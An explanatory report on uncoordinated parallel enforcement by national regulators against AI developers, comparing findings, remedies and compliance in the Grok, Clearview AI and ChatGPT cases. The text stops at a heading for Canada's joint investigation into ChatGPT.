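# When many national regulators act separately against one AI developer

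## What is uncoordinated parallel enforcement, and why does it happen?

AI developers offer their systems worldwide, but the public authorities with legal power to investigate and sanction them are mostly national. Parallel enforcement occurs when two or more authorities bring proceedings against the same company, over substantially the same conduct, in overlapping periods.

A clear case came in January 2026, after users found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, would turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. On 10 January Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, according to The Jakarta Post's *Govt temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). Two days later Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X, the social network where Grok posts. On 14 January Canada's Privacy Commissioner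 decided to widen an existing inquiry into X and open a related one into xAI, according to the Commissioner's office in *Privacy Commissioner of Canada expands investigation into social media platform X* (2026).

The three regulators had different concerns. Indonesia has strict rules against obscene material online, and its minister spoke of dignity and human rights. Ofcom wanted to know whether X had assessed the risk of illegal images reaching people in the UK and had taken proper steps against it. The Canadian inquiry focused on whether the companies had consent from the people in the pictures.

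Parallel proceedings are uncoordinated when each authority decides alone, with no shared decision and no agreed division of work.

### The edges of the definition

"The same company" needs to be read loosely. X Corp. runs the social network and xAI develops Grok. They are separate firms, but both have belonged to one holding company since March 2025, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). The Canadian office assessed each firm, reached findings that applied equally to both, and issued a single report, so treating them as one developer seems right.

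The phrase "the same conduct" excludes more cases. Canada's original inquiry into X, from February 2025, concerned the use of Canadians' personal information to train AI models. If its scope had not changed, it would not have run parallel to Ofcom's case. A Swedish decision involving Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition, is excluded for a different reason. The Swedish privacy authority ruled against the police for using Clearview's app, not against Clearview itself (Meyer, 2021, *European privacy activists launch international assault on Clearview AI’s facial recognition service*).

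Two regulators in one country can also act in parallel, because the definition counts authorities, not countries. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, contacted X and xAI about Grok in the same month as Ofcom. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) describes that contact as a request for clarity about the companies' safeguards. Such a request is not yet a proceeding, though a formal ICO case would be.

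Uncoordinated enforcement can also follow when campaigners file joint complaints that authorities decide separately. On 27 May 2021, four campaign groups lodged complaints about Clearview in the UK, France, Italy, Greece and Austria, and asked for a coordinated response. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* lists five separate decisions between December 2021 and May 2023. All five found the company's practices unlawful, but the sanctions ranged from no fine to a €20 million fine. The cases count as uncoordinated because the authorities issued no common decision, even if officials discussed them with each other.

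### Degrees of coordination

Few real cases sit at either extreme. From the loosest arrangement to the tightest, the main forms are these:

- **No contact.** Each authority acts on its own information and timetable. Indonesia's block of Grok appears to belong here.
- **Exchange of information.** Several European authorities opened their own investigations into ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI. They also formed a taskforce within the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body that brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Under the mandate in the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024), members were to share information about their dealings with OpenAI, coordinate their public statements and identify issues that needed a common approach. Each kept its own case.
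- **Shared evidence, separate outcomes.** The UK and Australian authorities opened a joint investigation into Clearview in July 2020 and gathered evidence together. Each then considered the outcome under its own law, as OAIC (2021), the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, explains. Australia ordered Clearview to stop collecting Australians' facial images and to destroy those it held, while the UK was still weighing what to do, according to IAPP's *OAIC, ICO conclude joint investigation into Clearview AI*, from the professional association for privacy staff.
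- **One report, several conclusions.** Canada's federal privacy office and those of Québec, British Columbia and Alberta investigated ChatGPT together and published joint findings in May 2026. They still parted ways on the result. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, the federal office rates the complaint conditionally resolved and the two western provinces rate it unresolved, because their consent rules differ. Québec split its answer by issue.
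- **A single binding decision.** One authority leads, the others have a say, and the result holds for all of them. The EU's data protection law provides for this in some cases.

The first form is plainly uncoordinated. On a strict reading, so is the second, because a taskforce that shares information neither makes decisions nor divides the work. The Clearview inquiry by Australia and the UK is harder to classify because the regulators coordinated on evidence but not on results. Identifying the stage at which authorities worked together is therefore more useful than labelling whole cases coordinated or uncoordinated.

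### Findings, remedies and compliance outcomes

Comparing parallel cases requires separating findings, remedies and compliance outcomes. A finding is an authority's conclusion on whether, and how, the company broke the law. A remedy is what the authority orders or recommends, such as a fine, deletion of data, a suspension or a change to the product. A compliance outcome is what the company did afterwards, as far as anyone can establish.

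France's case against Clearview had all of these in sequence. In December 2021, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, found the company's processing illegal (the finding) and ordered it to stop and to delete the data within two months (the remedy). Clearview did not comply. The CNIL fined it €20 million in October 2022 and another €5.2 million in May 2023, according to Privacy International. Judged only by findings and fines, the case would count as an enforcement success despite Clearview's noncompliance.

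Outcomes are also the hardest part to establish. In March 2026, X told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that its new measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but the office could not tell what total had been halved, and xAI supplied no figures for its separate Grok app. Many governments and the press were putting pressure on X when it announced on 14 January 2026 that Grok would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing, so no one outside the company can say with confidence which of them produced the change. Malaysia had blocked Grok on 11 January and made effective safeguards the condition for lifting the block, while Ofcom and the Canadian office had not yet reached any finding.

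### Why several authorities act at once

Parallel cases begin with extraterritorial scope, the reach of a country's law over companies established outside it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which national authorities apply, covers a foreign company if it offers goods or services to people in the EU, even free of charge, or monitors their behaviour there. The UK has its own version. The monitoring test matters most for a company like Clearview, which said in 2021 that it had never had a contract with an EU customer, according to Meyer. A British tribunal applied that test to Clearview in October 2025, after a lower tribunal had overturned the ICO's fine.

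Under Canada's test, the company must have a "real and substantial connection" to the country. For X and xAI, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada pointed to paying subscribers, terms of service that cover Canadian users, and audience size (about 8.8 million daily users for X and 1.3 million for xAI). It did not need to show an office or server in Canada, because Canadian case law does not require a physical presence for a service that operates through a website or app.

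Almost any successful AI product meets tests of this kind in almost every country where people use it, but each authority's power to protect people is much narrower. Ofcom notes that the UK's Online Safety Act concerns people in the UK and does not require platforms to restrict what people elsewhere can see. A platform can meet British demands by geoblocking, which means switching off a service or feature for users who appear to be in the UK. A British order might therefore do nothing for an Indonesian whose photograph Grok has altered, so Indonesia has good reason to bring its own case.

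No global regulator exists to take over the case from national ones. In *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights complains that state laws, online safety regimes and international protocols all tackle the same harms "in isolation", and it calls for cross-border baselines, citing the GDPR as a model. The criticism is fair, but the GDPR is an imperfect model because it gives Europe one set of rules while still leaving some companies facing a separate authority in every member state.

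In the EU, uncoordinated parallel enforcement comes from the limits of the one-stop-shop, the GDPR rule that puts one lead authority in charge of a company's cross-border cases. The rule depends on the company having a "main establishment" in the EU. The EDPB's *Guidelines 8/2022 on identifying a controller or processor’s lead supervisory authority* (2023) explain that this is normally the place where the company decides why and how to process personal data and has the power to implement those decisions. That country's authority leads the case, and authorities in other countries take part if the processing substantially affects their residents. The authorities are meant to agree on an outcome, and there is a formal procedure through the EDPB if they cannot.

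A company with no establishment in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) gets none of this. It must deal with the local authority in every member state where it is active, even if it appoints a representative in one of them. Clearview was in this position.

Opening an office may not be enough either. According to EDPB (2024), a company's EU headquarters counts as a main establishment only if it makes the relevant decisions and can have them implemented. If those decisions are made outside the EU, the one-stop-shop should not apply. The company bears the burden of proof, and the 2023 guidelines rule out "forum shopping", in which a firm claims to be based in the country it expects to be most lenient.

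OpenAI had no EU office until 15 February 2024, so national authorities could open investigations independently. After it set up OpenAI Ireland Limited, partway through its European cases, the Irish authority was expected to take the lead under the one-stop-shop, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*. The one-stop-shop covers only the GDPR, so it does not restrict a prosecutor in Paris, and it has not applied to the UK since Brexit.

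### Kinds of law and power

The same product can fall under several bodies of law, which is why even a single country may produce more than one case.

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. It applies to an AI system both when a developer collects training data and when the system produces statements or images about someone. The Canadian office treats a deepfake as the personal information of the person it depicts, even though the image is false.

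Online safety law instead requires platforms to assess risks and act against illegal content. Ofcom, for example, judges whether a platform's systems are adequate and does not rule on individual posts. The EU's counterpart is the Digital Services Act, much of which the European Commission enforces directly for the largest platforms. Hendrix and Jahangir report that on 8 January 2026 the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, while Ireland's media regulator said it was working through the Commission. Under this law the EU can act as one authority, whereas under the GDPR many national authorities might have acted separately.

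Consumer law forbids unfair or misleading treatment of customers, and in Brazil a consumer institute asked the federal government to suspend Grok. Criminal law involves prosecutors and courts, and Paris prosecutors said they would investigate the Grok images. Malaysia's communications regulator cited a criminal offence and said it would investigate individual X users, which is enforcement over the same images but not against the developer.

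Regulators' powers vary as much as their subject matter. Ofcom can require specific steps and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. EU data protection authorities can order a company to stop processing data or delete it, and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Australia's commissioner also issued a binding order to Clearview. Indonesia and Malaysia cut off access.

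Canada's federal Privacy Commissioner can only make recommendations. "I don't have the power to issue orders," the commissioner told members of Parliament, in testimony published on openparliament.ca. A binding order has to come from the Federal Court, which hears the case afresh and does not have to defer to the commissioner's findings, as *Moving On from the Ombuds Model for Data Protection* explains. British Columbia's commissioner, by contrast, can order an organisation to comply, according to *How Privacy Commissioners Can Help*, a guide from the BC Civil Liberties Association.

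The difference showed in the Grok case. The federal office recommended that X and xAI suspend Grok's image generator until they could prove their safeguards worked. The companies accepted the office's other recommendations but said a suspension was not warranted. IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* reports that when the findings came out in June 2026, the commissioner said the office lacked the means to enforce them effectively. However, binding power does not guarantee compliance, as Clearview ignored the CNIL's binding order.

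### Four developers

**Clearview AI** collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them, mainly to police forces. Many authorities issued decisions about it on nearly identical facts. The company had no office in the EU and said it had no customers there, so its case shows what separate enforcement can achieve against a company with little to lose locally.

**OpenAI** released ChatGPT in November 2022 and has users, revenue and now a subsidiary in Europe. Regulators' responses to ChatGPT have included independent national investigations, a taskforce and a joint inquiry, so OpenAI is the best subject for comparing how closely regulators coordinate over one product.

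A chatbot from the Chinese developer DeepSeek spread worldwide in January 2025. Within weeks, Italy and South Korea had acted separately against the company, which allows a comparison of how it treated each authority.

xAI and X faced the widest mix of laws in the shortest time. Grok's failure was public and easy to understand, yet authorities' responses ranged from document requests to outright blocks. The differences between those responses therefore reflect the authorities more than the facts.

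## What did each authority find and order against Clearview AI?

Between 2021 and 2024, authorities in nine countries ruled against Clearview over the same database. They largely agreed on what the company does and why it is unlawful, but differed on the remedy. There is no sign that Clearview has paid any of the European fines.

### How the service works

The CNIL's *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022) describes how the system works, from copying a photograph to selling a search. The other decisions describe it in much the same way.

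1. Software crawls freely accessible web pages and copies every image that contains a face. It draws on social networks, blogs, employers' staff pages and YouTube videos, taking whatever a visitor without an account could see. It does not filter out children. The only exclusion the CNIL found was a few hundred addresses belonging to popular adult sites.
2. An algorithm turns each face into a template, a set of numbers that describes its features.
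3. Clearview stores the template with the photograph, the address of the page it came from and any attached information, such as where someone took the picture.
4. A police officer uploads a photograph of an unknown person, perhaps a still from a security camera. The software computes a template from it and looks for similar ones in the database.
5. The officer gets back a set of matching pictures, each with a link to its source. Clearview offers no opinion on who the person is. The officer follows the links and works that out.

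The template makes the service legally sensitive because a template that can single out a person is biometric data, while a photograph is ordinary personal data. The GDPR prohibits processing biometric data for identification unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

Clearview's main defence was that European law did not apply. Because Clearview had no EU office, the authorities relied mainly on the GDPR's monitoring test. Clearview told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that monitoring means watching someone over time, whereas its software gives a snapshot of what is online at the moment of the search. It compared itself to Google and said any further investigation was the customer's own. The Garante's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Clearview AI* (2022) rejects the comparison because an ordinary search engine does not keep its own collection of faces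 and extract biometric templates from them. Clearview also keeps a picture after its owner has taken it offline.

The CNIL relied on the GDPR's wording, which covers processing "related to" monitoring as well as monitoring itself. A search result brings together a person's photographs and the web pages where they appear, which can reveal tastes, work or political opinions, and a repeat search shows what has changed. Clearview's best counterargument was that the EDPB's guidelines tie monitoring to the company's purpose and do not count every collection of online data, but this helps it little because it sells its tool for identifying strangers and learning more about them. The ICO also applied the monitoring test, and the question is still before the British courts. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing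 for 19 to 21 October 2026.

### The decisions in order

Hamburg's data protection authority handled a single person's complaint in 2021. It found that the GDPR applied to Clearview and that the company had wrongly refused to erase the complainant's data, but it imposed no fine, according to Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*.

Canada's federal privacy office and those of Québec, British Columbia and Alberta examined the whole database. In February 2021 they jointly found that Clearview had collected Canadians' images without consent, and called on it to stop and to delete the images. The three provinces issued binding orders that December. Australia issued its order in November 2021. Trowers & Hamlins, a British law firm, describes the Canadian and French orders as similar to the Australian one.

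The Garante ruled on 10 February 2022. It banned Clearview from further scraping images of people in Italy, ordered it to erase the data it held on them and gave it 30 days to appoint a representative in the EU. It also fined Clearview €20 million: €3.8 million each for breaching the GDPR's basic principles, its legal basis rules and its biometric data rules, €2 million each for breaching four articles on transparency and access, and €600,000 for not having an EU representative. Clearview could have settled by complying and paying half the fine within 60 days. During the investigation, Clearview had offered to delete the images of two complainants as a gesture of goodwill, while denying that any European authority had jurisdiction over it. It had also removed every mention of the GDPR from its privacy policy in March 2021, within weeks of the Garante's first letter.

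In the UK, the ICO announced a provisional fine of just over £17 million in November 2021. Its *Monetary Penalty Notice* (2022), dated 18 May, set the final amount at £7,552,800, or about €9 million. In a separate enforcement notice, the ICO ordered Clearview to stop obtaining UK residents' data and to delete what it had (ICO, 2022). By then Clearview no longer had British customers, and a trial in which five UK police organisations ran about 721 searches had ended. The ICO reasoned that people in the UK were still affected, because every search by a foreign police force could compare a face with theirs. Clearview's lawyer called any fine "incorrect as a matter of law" in a statement quoted in Silicon UK's *Clearview AI Fined £7.5m Over Facial Recognition Data*, and the company appealed.

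The Greek case began when one person was dissatisfied with Clearview's answer to a request for her data. The campaign group Homo Digitalis complained on her behalf and asked the authority to examine the company's practices as a whole. The Hellenic DPA's *Imposition of fine on Clearview AI, Inc* (2022) addressed both her complaint and the company's wider practices. It ordered Clearview to answer the request, banned it from collecting and processing the data of people in Greece, ordered it to delete that data and fined it €20 million.

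Clearview engaged little with some authorities, including France's CNIL. It answered part of a CNIL questionnaire in November 2020, then ignored the CNIL's order of November 2021 and two reminders, and sent nobody to the hearing in October 2022. The CNIL also found that Clearview had failed to cooperate. It fined the company €20 million and set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay in complying after two months, the highest daily rate French law allows. The EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023) notes that Clearview sent no proof of compliance within the deadline. In April 2023 the CNIL demanded a further €5.2 million, which equals 52 days at the daily rate.

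Austria's authority took nearly two years to decide the complaint it received and chose the mildest remedy of the later cases. On 10 May 2023, it ordered Clearview to erase the complainant's data and appoint an EU representative, according to the EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023). It did not impose a fine or a general ban.

The Dutch authority went furthest. In a decision dated 16 May 2024 and announced that September, it fined Clearview €30.5 million and issued four orders to end continuing violations, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. Clearview faced further penalties of up to €5.1 million if it disobeyed, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. The company's chief legal officer called the decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and … unenforceable" (Insurance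 Journal, 2024). Clearview had not formally objected to the decision, and the authority said the company could therefore no longer appeal the fine.

| Authority and date | Main breaches found | Order | Fine | Clearview's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, 2021 | Refusal to erase one person's data | Erase that person's data | None | Said it had deleted certain data |
| Canada (federal and three provinces), February 2021 | Collection without consent | Stop collecting and delete (binding only in the provinces) | None | Said it had ended its activity in Canada |
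| Australia, November 2021 | Collection of sensitive data without consent | Stop collecting and destroy | None | Sought review by a tribunal |
| Italy, 10 February 2022 | No legal basis; biometric data; purpose; storage; transparency; access; no EU representative | Stop, erase, appoint a representative | €20m | Denied jurisdiction; offered to delete two people's images |
| UK, 18 May 2022 | No legal basis; biometric data; storage; transparency; access and other rights; no impact assessment | Stop and delete | £7.55m | Appealed |
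| Greece, 13 July 2022 | No legal basis; biometric data; transparency; access; no EU representative | Stop, delete, answer one access request | €20m | None |
| France, 17 October 2022 and 13 April 2023 | No legal basis; access; erasure; failure to cooperate | Stop and delete, with a daily penalty | €20m, then €5.2m | No proof of compliance |
| Austria, 10 May 2023 | No legal basis; biometric data; purpose; excessive storage; no EU representative | Erase one person's data, appoint a representative | None | Filed submissions during the case |
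| Netherlands, 16 May 2024 | No legal basis; biometric data; transparency; access; no EU representative | End four continuing violations, with penalties up to €5.1m | €30.5m | Called the decision unlawful; did not object formally |

### Agreement on the findings

All six authorities that applied the GDPR or its UK version from 2022 onwards found that Clearview had no legal basis for its processing. It had no consent, so the only plausible basis was "legitimate interests", which allows a company to use data for its own purposes unless people's rights outweigh those purposes. The CNIL reasoned that people who post photographs might expect strangers to look at them, but could not reasonably expect a company they have never heard of to add them to a facial recognition system. The police's use of the service did not help Clearview's case, because the CNIL regarded the company's own purpose as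 purely commercial.

The regulators agreed slightly less about biometric data than the table might suggest. Italy, the UK, Greece, Austria and the Netherlands each found a separate breach of the GDPR's prohibition on processing it. France did not, but it counted the biometric templates against Clearview when it weighed the company's interests and when it set the fine. The difference seems not to have affected the outcome.

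Five of the six also found that Clearview had obstructed people who asked what it held on them. One French complainant needed seven letters and more than four months to get a partial answer. Clearview also limited requests to two a year and to data from the previous twelve months. The company told the Garante that it needed an official photograph because it did not know the names of the people in its database and had to guard against fraudulent requests. This was partly fair, since Clearview cannot search for a face without a picture, but the complainants had already supplied photographs, and the Garante saw no reasonable ground for demanding identity documents as well. The Austrian authority found no access breach. The complainant in that case had learned through an access request that Clearview held his image.

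The authorities did differ on a smaller point, the GDPR's limits on decisions made solely by machines. Italy charged Clearview with breaching these limits but dropped the charge because it had no technical evidence and the customer appeared to make any decision. The ICO listed a breach of the same limits, even though it saw no material difference between the UK and EU texts.

### Different remedies under one law

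The clearest contrast is between Greece and Austria. Each country's regulator applied the GDPR to one person's complaint from the same campaign, and both found Clearview's processing illegal. Greece imposed a €20 million fine and a ban covering everyone in the country, while Austria only ordered the deletion of one man's data. In *Clearview AI data use deemed illegal in Austria, however no fine issued*, a lawyer at noyb, the Austrian privacy group behind the complaint, objected that Clearview's processing now seemed to be "only considered illegal if you complain".

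The Austrian authority maintained that the complainant had no right to demand a general ban. In January 2025, a federal court disagreed with how the authority had handled the request and told it to decide again, according to the case log published by noyb. The log's last entry, from February 2025, shows no new decision.

Discretion also mattered in Greece. Officials there considered a reprimand but chose the fine to show how seriously they took the case, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by Greek and Italian newsrooms. "We don't expect to get the payment," one official said. Greece could therefore have reached a result close to Austria's with the same findings.

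The three fines of exactly €20 million reflect the GDPR's ceiling more than a common scale of fines. Clearview would not tell the CNIL its turnover, and the Garante had no figure either, so both used the fixed limit of €20 million. The alternative limit, 4% of turnover, would have been higher only if Clearview's turnover had exceeded €500 million, which is unlikely for a company that the press had valued at €130 million in early 2021.

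The Dutch fine was about one and a half times the size of the other EU fines, for a list of breaches close to Greece's. The UK's fine was less than half the size of those other EU fines, for a longer list of breaches. Timing is one relevant difference. The Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024) reports that the Dutch authority treated Clearview's persistence after sanctions by other European authorities as evidence of intent. Separate decisions can therefore build on one another. In 2022, Italy had similarly counted other authorities' interventions against Clearview, although it also gave the company credit for having no previous violations.

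Whether Clearview took part in the proceedings does not explain the differences in fines. It sent Italy's Garante two detailed defences and still received the maximum fixed fine. It also filed two submissions in Austria, which imposed no fine. It ignored the Greek authority and received the same fine as in Italy.

Each of these orders also applies only within one country, and the Austrian and Hamburg orders protect only one person each. Of the EU's 27 member states, only Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands issued orders in these cases that reach beyond individual complainants. People in Spain or Poland whose faces are in the database gained nothing directly from any of these orders, although the same legal reasoning would apply equally well to them.

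### The complaints of May 2021

Five joint complaints from Privacy International and its allies gave the authorities that received them a shared starting point. Each authority got the results of people's access requests, a technical account of the system and nearly identical legal arguments. One argument was that people who post a photograph do not "manifestly" make their biometric data public, so the exception to the GDPR's prohibition on processing such data did not apply. The complaints helped bring the cases together in the absence of a lead authority.

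Their effect varied by country. The Greek and Austrian cases began with them, but the CNIL had opened its investigation in August 2020, after complaints from individuals, and the ICO's joint investigation with Australia was already under way.

Italy's Garante opened its case on its own initiative after press reports. It questioned Clearview on 9 March 2021 and notified it of formal charges on 22 April, five weeks before the joint complaints in May. It added further charges in October after receiving more complaints, so the campaign may have broadened the case. EDRi's *Italian DPA fines Clearview AI for illegally monitoring and processing biometric data* (2022), written by campaigners, says that the May complaint motivated the fine, but the Garante's chronology does not support that.

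The Netherlands was not among the five countries. Its authority began an investigation on its own initiative and also received complaints about individuals' rights, then reached nearly the same findings. This suggests that the authorities agreed mainly because they shared a law and the facts were not seriously in dispute.

The authorities decided separately, but some drew on others' work. The CNIL obtained information from other European authorities under the GDPR's mutual assistance rules and used it to describe how Clearview's search tool works. The Garante cited the Hamburg and French cases as evidence that Clearview held Europeans' data. It also cited Sweden's ruling against the Swedish police to show that Clearview had served European police forces.

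### What Clearview paid, deleted and stopped

The EU fines add up to €95.7 million: €20 million each from Italy, Greece and France, a later €5.2 million from France, and €30.5 million from the Netherlands. The Dutch non-compliance penalties would bring the total to €100.8 million if they all became due. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) puts the total at nearly €100 million, while Vlačihová puts it at €107 million, which is more than the EU fines alone could reach. The €95.7 million is about three-quarters of the valuation the CNIL quoted for the company.

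Solomon found that Clearview had paid nothing by April 2025. Greece could not register its fine for collection because the company has no economic activity in Europe. The Greek consulate in New York had tried to deliver the decision in person, but nobody turned up to receive it. Italy had also gone through its consulate and was still waiting for a reply. No later country-by-country account of payments appears to exist. The UK fine was still in dispute in October 2026.

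There is almost as little evidence of deletion. Clearview told the Hamburg authority that it had deleted certain data, and it offered to do the same for two people in Italy. These are the company's own statements about individuals, and neither shows that it removed a country's residents from the database. In February 2025, 21 months after issuing an order about one man, the Austrian authority was still asking whether Clearview had deleted his data or was continuing to process it.

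Meanwhile the database grew. The ICO's notice cited more than 10 billion images on Clearview's website, up from an earlier figure of 3 billion, and Vlačihová puts the total at more than 60 billion by May 2025. Clearview may still have deleted some images, but it is unlikely to have carried out the French order. Its former chief executive said that deleting French residents' data was impossible because a photograph does not show who is French.

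Clearview withdrew from some markets. It told the Garante that it had closed its few European trial accounts in March 2020, after complaints reached it through European authorities, and had blocked access from European internet addresses. Solomon's reporters found that access from inside the EU seemed possible only through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Clearview also said it had ended all processing in Canada after Canadian commissioners opened proceedings. If so, early inquiries influenced where the company sold its product. The first European fine came almost two years after Clearview closed the trial accounts, so the fines cannot have caused its withdrawal from the EU.

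Leaving a country's market does not by itself remove residents' images from Clearview's database. In 2022, the ICO accepted that Clearview was no longer serving British customers, but found no indication that the company had reduced the number of UK residents' images. The Garante likewise found that the unlawful processing had continued after Clearview stopped offering its service in the EU. The company's statement about ending its activity in Canada also leaves it unclear whether it deleted images of people who live there.

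In February 2022, Italy ordered Clearview to appoint an EU representative, and Austria did the same in May 2023. This order is a simpler test of compliance because Clearview could obey it without deleting anything or needing a technical way to tell nationalities apart, and outsiders could easily see whether it had. Solomon reported in April 2025 that Clearview had never appointed a representative.

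In October 2026, Clearview was telling the British courts that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). This argument also suggests that the company had not deleted UK residents' data, which the ICO ordered it to do in 2022.

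## Did regulators reach the same conclusions about ChatGPT?

Regulators broadly agreed that OpenAI released ChatGPT before doing the groundwork that privacy law requires. They did not agree on whether a developer may train a model on personal data scraped from the web, and most never ruled on it. OpenAI behaved quite differently from Clearview. It answered the regulators' questions, changed its product and successfully challenged its one large fine in court.

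### Italy's four-week block

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, opened a case after reading about the leak in the press, and soon widened it beyond the leak. Its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which later closed the case, lists four concerns: OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, it had no evident legal basis for training on that data, ChatGPT could give false information about people, and it did not keep out children under 13, the minimum age in OpenAI's own terms.

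On 30 March, ten days after the leak, the Garante's president issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by geoblocking the country. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, which came to six demands:

- Publish a notice explaining how it trains on personal data, addressed to non-users as well as users, and show it to people before they sign up.
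- Give users and non-users in Italy a way to object to the use of their data for training.
- Let people have false statements about them corrected, or have their data deleted where correction was technically impossible.
- Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on either consent or legitimate interests.
- Ask users in Italy their age, and introduce real age verification by 30 September.
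- Run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante.

OpenAI wrote on 28 April that it had met the conditions due that month, and the Garante let ChatGPT return, as IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports. The Garante lifted the block after about four weeks, even though OpenAI had only partly met the condition on correcting false statements. OpenAI said only that it was still researching the problem and that people could write to it in the meantime.

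The information campaign went worse. OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, bought space in two dailies for one day, put up a web page and offered to make a video with the Garante. It had not agreed any of this in advance with the Garante, which objected strongly. OpenAI later called this a misunderstanding and pointed out that it had no marketing department at the time.

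### The €15 million fine and its annulment

The Garante brought formal charges in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million that November. The largest part, €9 million, was for three linked breaches: OpenAI could not show that it had chosen a legal basis before launch, its privacy policy did not explain training, and it did not check users' ages. Another €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for the publicity campaign, which the Garante had not approved. The remaining €320,000 was for failing to report the leak to the Garante. OpenAI had reported it to the Irish authority within the 72-hour limit and assumed that authority would pass the report on. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign.

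OpenAI's main defence on the legal basis was that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview, and that the GDPR applied only once Europeans discovered the service and began using it. The Garante answered that offering a free service worldwide is the company's own act, regardless of how the public responds, so the GDPR applied from launch day, 30 November 2022. OpenAI's first draft assessment of its legal basis dated from 24 February 2023, nearly three months later.

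OpenAI's fine was 1.58% of its 2023 turnover. A contributor to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) questioned whether it was proportionate, since Clearview had been fined only slightly more for mass biometric surveillance. The comparison is less informative than it looks because Clearview received the maximum fine available, whereas OpenAI's could have reached about €38 million, or 4% of its turnover.

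OpenAI had incorporated an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish authority formally recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. This was 20 days after the Garante brought its charges and almost nine months before it issued its decision. The Garante therefore split the case. It kept the breaches it considered complete before the recognition and sent Ireland those it considered ongoing, including false statements about people.

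The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, ruled on 18 March 2026 that the Garante should have handed over everything. The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company acquires an EU establishment during a case, so the judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion. Under that opinion, pending cases move to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The opinion is not binding, but the judge considered it authoritative.

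The Garante argued that the opinion covered only ongoing breaches, because it describes its subject as "mainly" such breaches. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". Sorting breaches by type would also force a court to examine the merits before it knew whether the authority had any power to act, and it could leave two authorities each handling part of the same case, as had happened here. By the same logic, the Garante would probably have kept its power to fine OpenAI if it had decided before 15 February 2024.

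The court annulled the whole decision, including the second campaign. It also released the guarantee for the full €15 million that OpenAI had posted to have the fine suspended in March 2025. It did not consider OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga observed that the court therefore never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR (PPC Land, *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, 2026). The contributor to the Cross-Border Data Forum thought the Garante's findings were hard to contest on the merits. OpenAI's late paperwork supports that view, but no court has confirmed the findings.

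There is no public report that the Garante has challenged the ruling. If it has not, OpenAI owes Italy nothing. OpenAI contested only the 2024 decision, so the ruling did not cover the April 2023 conditions.

### Japan, South Korea and the European complaints

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission warned OpenAI on 2 June 2023 not to collect sensitive personal data without consent, and told it to explain in Japanese what it used people's data for. The commission imposed no penalty but left open the possibility of further action.

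South Korea and Italy reached much the same finding about the March 2023 leak, but Italy's fine was more than a hundred times larger. South Korea's privacy commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, about €2,500, in July 2023 for failing to report the leak in time, and counted 687 affected users in the country. Italy's Garante fined the company €320,000 for the same type of failure, which concerned 440 people, even though it rated that breach as minor.

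Poland's data protection authority opened a case in September 2023 on a man's complaint that ChatGPT had produced false information about him, and that OpenAI had neither corrected it nor properly answered his request for his data. The privacy group noyb filed similar complaints in Austria in April 2024, over a public figure's date of birth, and in Norway in March 2025, for a man whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of murdering two of his children. No ruling on the merits of these complaints is publicly known. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma noted that other European authorities had passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland once it became the lead authority.

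### Canada's joint investigation

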